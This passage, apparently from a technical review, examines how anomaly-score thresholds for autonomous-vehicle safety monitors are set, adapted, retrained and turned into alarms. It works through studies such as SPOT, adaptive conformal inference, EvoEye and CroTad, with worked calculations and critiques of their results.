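Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on network traffic, where a burst of connection requests can indicate an attack. They initialised it with 1,000 values from one day and ran it on the next day's recording. With *q* = 0.01%, it detected 86% of the attack traffic and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the harmless traffic. Values of *q* between 0.001% and 0.1% all worked well, so *q* did not need to be exact. SPOT processed more than 1,000 values a second on a laptop, far more than a camera monitor needs.

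SPOT also assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same, so its updates refine the estimate for one kind of road but don't adapt when the road changes. A variant called DSPOT subtracts the average of the last *d* normal scores from each new score and applies SPOT to the remainder. This handles a change in the average but not in the spread or the shape of the tail. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes DSPOT as only slightly relaxing SPOT's assumption.

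This limitation appeared in a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field. The large deviations from the local average were mostly upwards for the first 8,000 minutes and mostly downwards afterwards. DSPOT's upper threshold stayed too high because the algorithm keeps every excess it has recorded. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent ones. In another test, also unrelated to driving, DSPOT flagged the fall in a French electricity company's share price after an explosion at one of its power stations.

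Researchers still use SPOT, though not always on its own. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies the SPOT threshold by an additional factor and excludes the start-up period from its reported detection results, whereas a monitor in a car must also cover the first minutes of a drive.

Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2025) applied extreme-value fitting to vehicle data in *STREAM-VAE*. They recorded brake torque, pedal position, speed and other signals from a fleet of test vehicles, and added artificial faults. They set the threshold with a tail fit, or with a plain quantile if too few scores lay in the tail. But they set it once on normal data and then held it fixed, so their experiment doesn't test updating on the road.

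### Abstaining after a change

A threshold estimated from a few scores is uncertain, and the methods described so far ignore that uncertainty. *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2024) presents an algorithm that accounts for it using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a range around an estimate that remains valid however often someone checks it as data arrive.

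1. Choose the quantile that separates normal from anomalous scores, for example 99%.
2. Use the scores since the last detected change to calculate a lower and an upper bound for that quantile.
3. Flag a new score above the upper bound, accept one below the lower bound, and abstain if it falls in between.
4. Split the recent scores at each possible point and calculate separate bounds for the earlier and later parts. If the two ranges don't overlap at some point, the distribution has changed, so discard the older scores and start again.
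5. If stored datasets are available, add one to the recent scores when its bounds, and no other dataset's, overlap with those of the current stream.

The abstentions replace a fixed start-up period. They are frequent at first, when the bounds are far apart, and become rarer as scores accumulate. Sun and colleagues also prove that a method that never abstains cannot keep the number of mistakes constant as the stream gets longer, even if the distribution never changes.

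They compared the algorithm with three others on 1,000 artificial streams of 2,000 scores each. An algorithm makes a mistake when it disagrees with the true 99% quantile at that moment.

| Method | Abstentions, no change | Mistakes, no change | Abstentions, with changes | Mistakes, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequences | 12% | 0 | 33% | 5 |
| Fixed threshold after a long start-up | 30% | 5 | 30% | 195 |
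| DSPOT | 15% | 9 | 15% | 225 |
| Running quantile | 0% | 4 | 0% | 219 |

When the distribution changed, DSPOT and the running quantile made about as many mistakes as the fixed threshold, so updating alone did not help. Confidence sequences made far fewer mistakes but abstained on a third of the scores. With suitable stored datasets, abstentions fell to 19% of scores and mistakes fell to two.

A car needs a rule for how to respond when the monitor abstains. Treating an abstention as an alarm may make the car slow down repeatedly whenever the road changes, while ignoring it effectively turns the monitor off in new surroundings, where it is most useful. Stored datasets for known contexts, much like the table of thresholds described earlier, would shorten the periods of abstention.

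The other experiments used images of handwritten digits and anomaly scores from cloud computing services. None used driving data, and Sun and colleagues say their algorithms don't apply to gradual drift or to scores that depend on earlier ones. Both are common on the road, where daylight fades gradually and consecutive frames look alike.

Their definition of a mistake is another obstacle, because it treats the highest 1% of scores as anomalies in every situation. In a fog bank where every frame is dangerous, a monitor that made no mistakes under this definition would raise an alarm on only one frame in a hundred.

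### When the hazard becomes the new normal

A slowly growing hazard can raise the threshold along with the score. Suppose dirt builds up on a lens, and the average score rises by 0.01 a minute from 0.038. After about four minutes it passes a fixed threshold of 0.076. DSPOT instead compares each score with a recent average. With the 450-value window that Siffer and colleagues used for the magnetic field, that average covers the last 45 seconds, and the score stays only about 0.004 above it however long the drift lasts. The share of frames with an alarm rises from 0.1% to about 0.2% and stays there, even after 20 minutes, when the score is more than six times its normal level.

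Aghaei Attar and colleagues report the opposite result on exoskeleton data. They set the threshold at the running mean of the smoothed errors plus *z* standard deviations, and let *z* vary between 2 and 10. This method gave an F1 of 84.7%, compared with 79.1% for an earlier dynamic threshold. They describe it as particularly effective for slow drifts, but don't give a separate figure for them. The result also depends on how fast the fault grows relative to the memory of the running mean, and they report neither.

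Their formula for *z* adds the relative changes in the mean and standard deviation when the values above the threshold are left out, then divides the sum by the number of those values plus the number of unbroken runs they form. If the errors are absolute values, each relative change is at most 1 and the divisor is at least 1, so the result never exceeds 2. The lower limit would then keep *z* at 2 permanently, so either the software differs from the printed formula or the improvement has another cause.

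Limiting the speed of updates slows a threshold's adaptation to a persistent hazard but doesn't stop it. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a new extreme-value threshold in each time window if at least 30 scores exceed the 98% quantile, which takes about 1,500 scores. The new threshold is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the fitted one, and it can't differ from the old one by more than 5%. That limit takes effect only if the fitted threshold is more than twice the old one, so usually the averaging alone restricts the change. A threshold that rises by 5% per window still doubles in 15 windows.

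Another safeguard is to stop updating during alarms, as SPOT does by leaving out every score above its threshold. The drawback is that a harmless change large enough to cause alarms can keep causing them. On the hypothetical motorway with tunnels, a threshold suited to the open road would cause an alarm on every tunnel frame. Because the monitor wouldn't update on those frames, the alarm would continue until the car came out. Without the safeguard, the monitor would adapt to the tunnel, but it would also adapt to a failing camera. The scores alone can't distinguish the two, which is a reason to combine updating with context, such as a map that shows the tunnel.

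### A fixed limit behind a moving one

A fixed upper limit can catch anomalies that a moving threshold misses because it has adapted to them. The best-measured example protects a car's object tracker from overload. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which manipulated images make the detector report phantom objects. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, then has to compare more and more objects and falls behind.

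The monitor calculates an anomaly score by comparing six quantities, such as the number of tracked objects and the share that find a match in the new frame, with their running averages. Each new value has a weight of 2%, so after a lasting change an average takes about 34 frames to move halfway to the new level. The monitor updates its averages only while the anomaly score is at or below the threshold and no fixed limit is in force. A single high score triggers a restriction on the number of new objects, and three within five frames trigger the deletion of doubtful ones. Separately, fixed limits restrict how many objects the tracker compares, whatever the anomaly score.

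Gu and colleagues ran the attack on a public set of pedestrian videos, using the kind of small computer found in vehicles and robots. They counted how often processing a frame took longer than 50 milliseconds.

| Defence | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Adaptive monitor only | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Fixed limits only | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Both | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

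The adaptive monitor alone met the deadline on no frames, and the fixed limits alone met it on only a fifth. Together they met it on almost all frames. This supports using a fixed limit as a backstop, but it doesn't show that the limit would transfer to new roads, because Gu and colleagues set the limits using attack-free frames from the same video.

In a test of tracking accuracy, the monitor was in its deletion mode on 341 of 400 frames and removed all 1,361 tracks that began on those frames, including any that belonged to real people. The limits kept the tracker fast, but it may still be unsafe if it discards new pedestrians.

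For an anomaly score, a similar backstop would be a ceiling that the moving threshold cannot exceed. A ceiling of 0.086, the value for a 0.01% false alarm rate in SelfOracle's example, would catch the dirty lens after about five minutes. But the ceiling is itself a fixed threshold, so one low enough to catch hazards on an easy road may cause constant alarms on a difficult one. A limit with a physical basis, such as stopping distance, avoids this problem for scores that measure distance or time.

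### Learning from errors

Error-feedback methods also observe outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known rule for forecasts that come with a margin of error. For example, a monitor might predict the car's smallest distance to an obstacle over the next second and subtract a correction in case the prediction is too optimistic. It sets the correction at a quantile of past prediction errors, as ordinary conformal prediction does. At a level of 5%, the correction is the value that 5% of past errors exceeded. The rule then changes the level after each outcome:

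new level = old level + *g* × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the real distance was smaller than the corrected prediction and 0 otherwise. The step size *g* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. With a target of 0.05 and *g* = 0.01, one error lowers the level by 0.0095, from 0.05 to 0.0405, which makes the correction larger. Each success raises the level by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one error.

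Six errors in a row would lower the level from 5% to −0.7%. No finite correction corresponds to a negative level, so the rule makes the correction infinite, and the monitor raises an alarm at every step until 14 successes bring the level back to zero. An infinite correction can't be too small, so no errors occur during these steps, which is why the rule needs no assumption about the data.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* steps, the average error differs from the target by at most

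(max(*a*, 1 − *a*) + *g*) / (*Tg*)

where *a* is the starting level. If *a* equals the target of 0.05, the bound is 0.96/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.096 after 1,000 steps and 0.0096 after 10,000. At ten steps a second, the average error is therefore certain to be below 14.6% after 100 seconds, and between about 4% and 6% after 17 minutes.

The same proof gives a much tighter limit on the dangerous side, where the monitor makes too many errors. Since the level cannot fall below −*g*, the number of errors can exceed the target share by at most (*a* + *g*)/*g*. In this example that is six, so there can be at most 56 errors in 1,000 steps and 506 in 10,000. The looser bound also covers the opposite case, in which the monitor makes too few errors because its corrections are larger than necessary.

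Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on share prices. For each share, they predicted a range for how much the price would vary the next day, and the range was meant to be right 90% of the time. The comparison method set its range from a sliding window of the last 1,250 trading days and did not adjust for its errors. Its accuracy over two-year periods moved far from 90% for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With error feedback, accuracy stayed close to 90%. The paper shows four of the twelve shares examined, chosen because the sliding window clearly failed on them, but error feedback worked well on all twelve. However, share prices provide ideal feedback, because the correct answer always arrives the next day and the forecast doesn't change it.

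### A monitor for simulated racing cars

Lin and colleagues, who ran the cart-pole experiment, brought the rule to vehicles. Their monitor predicts the safety margin in five steps.

1. A neural network takes the car's last five positions, speeds and headings and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor calculates the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required minimum distance. The result is the predicted safety margin.
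3. Five steps later, it compares the predicted margin with the real one and stores the difference.
4. It sets the correction at a quantile of the stored differences and updates the level with Gibbs and Candès's rule, using a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005.
5. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than the correction.

For example, if the predicted margin is 0.25 metres and the correction is 0.30 metres, the car might come too close, so the monitor raises an alarm.

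Large corrections cause many false alarms, so Lin and colleagues added incremental learning. The monitor saves the situations with the largest prediction errors, sorts them into clusters and trains an extra prediction network for each cluster. While driving, it uses the network whose training data best match the current situation. The original network is still needed because a retrained one predicted corners better but straight sections worse.

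Both case studies were simulated. In one, a model racing car drove around a square corridor 1.5 metres wide, guided by 21 lidar rays. The researchers then removed up to five rays or added noise to the distances. In the other, they trained a racing car on a two-lane track with one other vehicle, then tested it with up to five. The table shows results for the most severe version of each change, averaged over ten trials.

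| Correction | Recall, five rays missing | Precision | Recall, noisy lidar | Precision | Recall, five vehicles | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 79% | 97% | 82% | 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 85% | 90% | 79% | 90% | 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% | 87% | 63% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 92% | 96% | 61% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive conformal and extra networks | 94% | 76% | 98% | 79% | 98% | 59% |

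The full monitor also warned earliest, on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps before a violation, out of a possible five. Without any correction, the average was 2.9 to 4.2 steps.

Error feedback raised recall with noisy lidar and with five vehicles, but it lowered precision considerably. In those two conditions, the ordinary correction was large enough in only 72% and 64% of cases, against a target of 90%. With missing rays, it was already large enough in 88% of cases, so error feedback had little to correct and made no difference to recall.

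With the missing rays, too, the average was a poor measure of danger. The monitor's correction was large enough in nearly nine out of ten cases, but it still missed 44% of violations. The prediction network did worst at corners, so the remaining errors may have come when the car was closest to the walls.

Extra networks solved most of this problem, raising recall to 94%. But Lin and colleagues trained them on data from the same kind of fault, for up to 4,000 passes. Their results therefore apply to a car that has already encountered that kind of fault and had time to retrain.

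The poor results for robust conformal prediction are weak evidence against robust methods in general. A robust correction should never be smaller than the ordinary one from the same calibration data, so it should be large enough at least as often. Yet in normal conditions in the corridor, the robust correction was large enough in 41% of cases and the ordinary one in 92%, so the two evidently did not use the same calculation. Lin and colleagues give a better argument against using robust methods here. They estimated the shift in the prediction errors at 14 to 45 percentage points, more than a robust method with a 10% target can accommodate.

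Lin and colleagues also confirmed that the average error stayed within the theoretical limits, but those limits are wide for a run of 200 steps. Monitoring starts after step 15, and over the remaining 185 steps the bound permits an average error of up to 21% instead of 10%. At first, the monitor has only about half a dozen differences to rank, while ordinary conformal prediction needs at least nine for a 10% limit. Both studies also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, but a real car has to estimate these with the same sensors that may be failing.

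### Late and missing feedback

An error-feedback monitor can't be updated from a prediction until the outcome is known. In Lin and colleagues' monitor this takes five steps, so after a sudden change, five predictions can be wrong before the level starts to adjust. As printed, their algorithm also compares each outcome with the current correction instead of the one used for that prediction. The average it keeps on target is therefore not exactly the error rate of the corrections used to raise alarms.

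Using distances as feedback at least provides an outcome at every step. A monitor that learned only from crashes would have almost no data, and the first crash it learned from could be fatal.

The feedback becomes misleading if the car acts on an alarm. If the monitor correctly predicts a collision and the car brakes, the real distance to the obstacle becomes larger than predicted, which the rule counts as a success. With a target of 0.05 and *g* = 0.01, ten seconds of braking at ten steps a second would raise the level from 5% to 10% and shrink the correction, so the monitor would be less cautious after each rescue. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't show this effect because their simulated cars kept driving after an alarm.

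Engineers can freeze the level during an intervention and exclude the distances recorded then. The monitor would then update the level only from situations it classified as safe, and engineers could not tell from those data which alarms were unnecessary. To find out, they could simulate what the car would have done without braking, though the result depends on the accuracy of the simulation. They could also run the monitor in a car where its alarms have no effect, which requires a safety driver.

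### Many errors in one bad stretch

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee of adaptive conformal prediction weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream. A car can meet such an average even when it is wrong on 58 steps in a row, if it was right on the 1,000 easy steps before them.

With a target of 0.05 and *g* = 0.01, 1,000 successes on a quiet road raise the level from 5% to 55%. The correction is then so small that more than half of past prediction errors exceeded it. If the road suddenly becomes difficult, each error lowers the level by only 0.95 percentage points, so 58 errors can occur in a row before the correction becomes infinite. At ten steps a second, that is almost six seconds of overly optimistic predictions. The error rate over the whole period is 5.5%, which is within the guarantee.

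Capping the level prevents most of this. With a cap of 10%, at most 11 errors can occur in a row, which takes about one second. The bound on the total number of errors still holds, because a lower level only makes the correction larger. However, the monitor raises more false alarms on quiet roads than its target would allow.

A larger step size also shortens the run of errors. Starting from 55%, a step size of 0.05 allows 12 consecutive errors instead of 58. But the level then swings widely, and from a starting level of 5%, two errors are enough to make the correction infinite. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size grows with the square root of the change in the ideal level from one step to the next, so if the ideal level changes four times as fast, the best step size is twice as large. That rate of change isn't known in advance, and it differs between a motorway at noon and a city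 at dusk.

A monitor can instead run several copies of the rule with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have recently performed best. Gibbs and Candès developed this idea in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). It removes the need to pick one step size, but the weights depend on the same outcomes as the rule itself. If those outcomes are late or distorted by braking, every copy updates its threshold incorrectly.

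## Learning or retraining the monitor instead of moving the threshold

Moving the threshold can't fix a monitor that gives a harmless shadow a higher score than a dangerous bend. Engineers can instead change how the monitor scores scenes, either by retraining it on scenes it got wrong or by training it to predict failures directly. If scores for normal driving then stay low on every road, one threshold can work for all of them.

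### Retraining on false alarms

SelfOracle's autoencoder learns from unlabeled images of normal driving, which a car on the road produces all the time. But when the monitor has just raised an alarm, it is hard to tell which images are normal. To decide, *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (Stocco and Tonella, 2020) proposed checking how well the car was driving at that moment.

1. The monitor raises an alarm because the reconstruction error is above the threshold.
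2. A separate process checks a measure of driving quality. This is either the steering network's uncertainty or the car's distance from the centre of the road.
3. If the measure is good, the process stores the frame as a likely false alarm. If it is poor, the frame goes into a separate store of anomalies.
4. The system retrains the autoencoder with extra copies of the likely false alarms.
5. It fits a new Gamma curve to the errors and derives a new threshold.

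On one track in the Udacity simulator, retraining the monitor cut its false alarm rate from 5.12% to 0.09% in sunshine and from 13.48% to 1.05% in light rain. The monitor caught the only two failures, both in the rain, before and after retraining, but two failures are far too few to show that retraining preserved recall.

Stocco and Tonella measured these rates with the old threshold, although their method calls for a new one. Refitting the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would let false alarms rise back to about 5%, so the benefit of retraining would have to appear as higher recall. The car also drove the same track again for the test, so the result shows that a monitor can learn a road it has already driven, but not that it would work on a new one, as threshold transfer requires.

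In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella extended the experiment to three tracks and replaced the extra copies with weights. They weighted each image in proportion to its reconstruction error, so the scenes the network reconstructs worst have the most influence on retraining. The table shows results for an autoencoder that compresses each image to 16 numbers. False alarms are frames flagged during sunny driving, and recall is measured over the three seconds before failures in increasingly heavy rain. The two figures after retraining are for the uncertainty check and the road-centre check.

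| Track | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 148 | 0 / 16 | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Jungle | 201 | 44 / 2 | 77% | 84% / 84% |
| Mountain | 114 | 5 / 5 | 86% | 100% / 100% |

Recall did not rise in every configuration. With a smaller autoencoder that compresses each image to two numbers, as SelfOracle's did, recall on the Jungle track fell from 36% to 32% with the uncertainty check and to 28% with the road-centre check. All recall figures for that track after retraining are multiples of 4%, which suggests the test had only 25 windows, so the loss may amount to one or two windows.

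The gains in recall also need an explanation. The threshold again stayed at its old value, so more frames could exceed it only if errors in the rain went up. Retraining meant up to 50 more passes over sunny images, which may have made the network worse at everything else. Stocco and Tonella compared weighting with their earlier copying method, but not with the same amount of ordinary extra training.

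Retraining also didn't remove the need to tune thresholds. Each track had its own autoencoder, steering network and thresholds. The threshold on reconstruction error was 318, 326 or 253, depending on the track. The method used further thresholds to decide which alarms were false, and these also varied by track. The limit on steering uncertainty was about 10⁻² on the Jungle track and, if the printed value is right, about 10⁻¹⁵ on the Lake track. The permitted distance from the road centre was 0.5 metres on the narrow Jungle track and 1.5 metres on the other two.

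### Hazards stored as harmless

Both quality checks measure lane keeping. The simulated tracks had no other road users, so a car that stayed near the centre with a confident steering network was driving well. On a public road, the same car could be centred and confident while a child steps off the kerb ahead. If the child steps back before the car arrives, there is no collision, and the process stores the frames as a false alarm. After retraining, the autoencoder reconstructs such scenes well, so the monitor may not raise an alarm the next time.

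Weighting frames by error makes this mistake worse, because the monitor would learn most strongly to accept the hazards with the largest errors. In SelfOracle's worked example, the average error is 0.038, so a wrongly stored frame with an error of 0.10 would count 2.6 times as much as an average one.

Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that a monitor can lose sensitivity if the driving system happens to behave reasonably in scenes that should count as anomalies. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but the quality checks could detect every hazard in those experiments.

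One safeguard is to have someone review the frames before they enter the training data. Ferreira and colleagues say it is common industrial practice to store many frames during driving and label them later, by hand, with other sensors or with other models. The frames have to be selected because there is so much data. Aslam and colleagues cite a sensor setup that generates about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. In their test car, alarms trigger recordings that are useful for correcting false alarms, but nothing is recorded when both monitors miss a hazard. A training set built only from alarms therefore lacks the cases in which the threshold was too high.

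Reviewers may also not have time to check every alarm. To reduce alarm fatigue, *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) treats every alarm as false during retraining unless an operator has confirmed it. This default suits the paper's application, which monitors the processor and memory use of seven backend services for automated valet parking. A driving-hazard monitor retrained this way would learn to ignore real hazards that nobody had reviewed.

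Their results do show that retraining can repair most of the damage from a software update. The system's F1 was 0.69 before the update, 0.52 after it and 0.65 after retraining, which an operator started. The retrained system still scored 0.69 on data from before the update because the retraining mixed recent cases with older ones. The system advised the operator to retrain only when three statistical tests for drift agreed, and each test has its own fixed cut-off.

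### Predicting collisions from inside the driving software

Waiting for a monitor to make mistakes on the road is slow, and some of those mistakes end in crashes. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) look for them in simulation instead. Their monitor predicts whether the car will collide within the next three seconds, rather than measuring how unfamiliar an image is.

The monitor was tested on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. It reads Apollo's detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and the steering, throttle and brake commands. A small network combines these signals from the last ten frames into a risk score between 0 and 1. It takes about 6 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

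The monitor then improves in rounds.

1. Train it on an initial set of simulated scenarios, with every frame in the three seconds before a collision labeled unsafe.
2. Pick an earlier scenario at random and create a new one, either by changing its speeds, positions and timings slightly or by drawing new values from the whole range. Slight changes are more likely where the monitor's errors are large or uneven and few scenarios have yet been run.
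3. Simulate the new scenario and compare the risk scores with what happened.
4. After every ten new scenarios, retrain the monitor on all the data collected so far.

Cheng and colleagues ran five rounds in each of two settings, a motorway where other vehicles cut in and an intersection without protected turns. They set the thresholds on safe scenarios so that 5% or 1% of frames would cause false alarms. The table gives recall per frame. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for minimum safe distances, calculated from a physical model.

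| Monitor | Motorway, 5% | Motorway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| New monitor, initial training | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |
| With random extra scenarios | 51.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% | 52.8% |
| With scenarios chosen by error | 53.9% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

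Most of the improvement over the older monitors came from the initial training. Choosing scenarios by the monitor's errors added little compared with choosing them at random, especially on the motorway at the 1% setting. The initial monitor's recall there varied by about nine percentage points across three training runs, so a difference of 0.4 points is too small to be meaningful. Choosing scenarios by the monitor's errors helped more on collisions that the initial monitor had missed. At the 5% setting on the motorway, it raised recall on these collisions from 25.3% to 39.8%, while searching for scenarios that make the car crash raised it to 31.1%.

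It is also unclear how much the monitor gains from combining all four kinds of signal. At the 1% setting, a version using only the predicted paths of other road users had a slightly higher F1 than the full monitor in both settings.

The false alarm rates are high for a car, and at 5% a single alarm is nearly worthless as evidence. The three seconds before a collision contain about 59 labeled frames. If these were independent, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of them would have a 95% chance of raising at least one. SelfOracle raised at least one alarm before 97.3% of motorway collisions, and the new monitor did so before 81.3%. When Cheng and colleagues required ten alarms in a row, the figures were 12.0% for SelfOracle and 34.7% for the new monitor.

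The experiment doesn't show whether one threshold works on both the motorway and the intersection, because the researchers report no test of a threshold from one on the other. The published precision, recall and frame counts imply false alarm rates between 4.3% and 5.6% at the 5% setting, for all four monitors on both roads. One shared threshold per monitor would be unlikely to produce such similar rates, so the researchers probably calibrated separately for each road.

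### The simulator's mix of crashes

A supervised monitor needs failures to learn from. The initial training sets had 33 collisions on the motorway and 110 at the intersection, where 62% of the simulated scenarios ended in a crash. Manufacturers could not collect data with so many crashes on public roads.

The mix of scenarios also affects how a score should be interpreted. A network trained in this way learns to output the probability of a collision in its training data, where 3.1% of motorway frames and 12.0% of intersection frames were unsafe. Suppose both monitors estimate those probabilities perfectly, and the car drives on roads where only one frame in 10,000 is unsafe. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a collision probability of about 0.3% for the motorway monitor and 0.07% for the intersection monitor. The common default alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore be far too sensitive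 on real roads, and by a different factor for each monitor.

Setting the threshold from a false alarm rate, as Cheng and colleagues did, avoids this error. But the safe scenarios used for calibration came from the same simulator, with the same five or six other vehicles in each. The test scenarios came from the same ranges of speeds and positions as the training scenarios, so recall on a different type of junction is unknown. Cheng and colleagues also list differences between simulation and real roads in sensor behaviour, vehicle dynamics and traffic as a limitation.

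### Where the cut-off goes in "threshold-free" methods

Some researchers try to avoid the threshold by training a network to make the alarm decision itself. *CroTad* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) describes its detector as threshold-free. The detector looks for unusual stretches, such as detours, in the routes of taxis in Porto and buses in Brisbane, and doesn't predict collisions.

CroTad divides the map into hexagonal cells and describes each stretch of a route by the last five or ten cells. A clustering algorithm groups similar stretches between the same start and destination. CroTad labels stretches in smaller-than-average groups "unusual" and the rest "normal". A network then learns through reinforcement learning, trying out decisions and receiving rewards or penalties based on these labels. In use, it chooses the decision with the higher expected reward.

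The threshold reappears in the rewards. Let *r* be the share of stretches labeled unusual.

1. A correct alarm earns (2 − *r*)/*r*, and a missed unusual stretch costs the same amount.
2. Correctly staying silent earns 1/(1 − *r*), and a false alarm costs that amount.
3. The next stretch of road arrives whatever the network decides, so only the immediate reward matters.
4. If *q* is the probability that the stretch is unusual, an alarm has the higher expected reward when *q*(2 − *r*)/*r* > (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*).

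Solving for *q* gives the hidden threshold.

| Share labeled unusual | Alarm when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

For rare anomalies, the cut-off is about half the share of stretches that the clustering labels unusual. It therefore adapts to each dataset, but it depends on the clustering settings rather than on how harmful a mistake would be. A route with few recorded detours gets a very sensitive detector, whether or not detours there are dangerous.

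An experiment with simpler rewards confirms that rewards act as a threshold. Xue and colleagues gave 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, which puts the cut-off at 50%. Recall on taxi trips that switched to another route fell from 92% to 67%, while precision rose from 90% to 91%, as it usually does with a higher threshold.

CroTad also has other adjustable cut-offs. One determines how often vehicles must visit a cell before it counts as part of the normal route, and two others control how much noise the training tolerates. To classify a single point, the detector counts how many of the overlapping stretches containing it the network has flagged, then compares that count with an adjustable threshold. Someone still has to choose the clustering settings, although this may be more intuitive than choosing a threshold on a score, as Xue and colleagues argue.

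On real bus routes, where people had marked departures from the official route, the detector reached an F1 of 0.82, against 0.39 for the best competitor. The main tests used artificial detours, and every route had its own history of normal trips, which a car on an unfamiliar road lacks.

The backend monitor from Stuttgart contains a similar hidden threshold. Its learning agent chooses among seven anomaly detectors and receives 40 points for a correct alarm, −15 for a false one, −20 for a miss and 0.1 for correctly staying silent. With these rewards, an alarm has a higher expected reward than silence once the probability of an anomaly exceeds about 20%. Weiß and colleagues found the reward values by experiment. The detectors, which include SPOT, also have their own settings.

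Setting the cut-off through rewards can still be better than setting it on a score. If engineers base the rewards on the harm caused by misses and false alarms, the implied threshold has a clear meaning, as it does in the harm-based rule for car parks and motorways described earlier. Neither system bases its rewards on such an analysis.

### Every update is a new monitor

Retraining changes every score, so the evidence for the old monitor's error rates no longer applies to the new one. Engineers can reset the threshold using stored normal drives kept out of the retraining. Recall is harder to check, because a failure used for training can't also be used for an independent test. The motorway test for EvoEye had only 25 collisions. If a monitor caught all 25, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall was above 89%.

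Frequent updates make this worse, because engineers who keep picking the best version on the same 25 collisions are partly picking versions that did well by chance. A monitor that retrained itself during a drive would leave no time for such a test. Stocco and Tonella listed revalidation as an unsolved problem in 2020, and the extra networks that Lin and colleagues trained for their simulated racing cars pose the same problem.

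Cheng and colleagues avoid it by doing all the retraining before deployment. The monitor's parameters then stay fixed on the road, so engineers can validate one version and know that the car is running it. But the monitor can't adapt to a new road until the next release. Cheng and colleagues leave safe adaptation during driving for future work.

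## From a threshold crossing to an alarm and a vehicle response

A monitor scores every frame, but a car can't brake each time a single frame crosses the threshold. At ten frames a second, there are 36,000 frames an hour. If every crossing counts as an alarm, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means 360 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.01% still means 3.6. For one false alarm in 100 hours, engineers would need a threshold that only one normal frame in 3.6 million exceeds. Even if frames were independent, it would take 300 hours of alarm-free driving to show with 95% confidence that a threshold met that target.

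Designers therefore add a rule that decides which crossings become alarms. Many also add a range of responses, so that a doubtful alarm doesn't lead straight to an emergency stop.

### Combining several frames

Most of these rules amount to an ordinary threshold on a new score, which the monitor computes from the last few frames.

| Rule | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of the last ten scores | One odd frame counts for only a tenth |
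| Window maximum | Highest of the last 30 scores | Crossings close together become one long alarm |
| Three in a row | Lowest of the last three scores | Bursts of one or two frames don't count |
| Three of five | Third-highest of the last five scores | As above, but one low frame doesn't restart the count |

Engineers can compute the new score on recordings of normal driving and set its threshold with any of the methods described earlier. They shouldn't reuse a threshold set for single frames. If 1% of frames cross that threshold, 26% of three-second windows contain at least one crossing when the crossings are independent, but only about 4% do when the crossings come in clusters averaging ten frames.

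Cars on the road already use such rules. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in the 2017 Volvo XC90. When the car's roll rate and acceleration swing past a limit three times within a short period, the system classifies this as running off the road and tightens the driver's seat belt. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, described below, this function activated 1.7 seconds after the impact although the car was still on the road, which the NTSB attributes to the car's second contact with the pedestrian. Requiring three crossings keeps a single jolt from triggering the function, but a different event that shakes the car in the same way can still trigger it.

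### Three in a row

Suppose 1% of normal frames cross the threshold and frames are independent.

1. The probability that three particular frames all cross is 0.01³, or one in a million.
2. A new alarm also requires that the frame before them did not cross, which has a probability of 0.99.
3. With 36,000 frames an hour, this gives 0.036 alarms an hour, or one every 28 hours.

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that pushes one frame over the threshold will usually push the next one over too. The rule therefore reduces false alarms by less than the factor of 10,000 expected if frames were independent. In every row of the table below, 1% of frames cross the threshold, and only the chance that one crossing follows another changes.

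| Chance that the next frame also crosses | Separate runs of crossings an hour | Alarms an hour with three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 356 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 180 | 45 |
| 90% | 36 | 29 |
| 97% | 11 | 10 |

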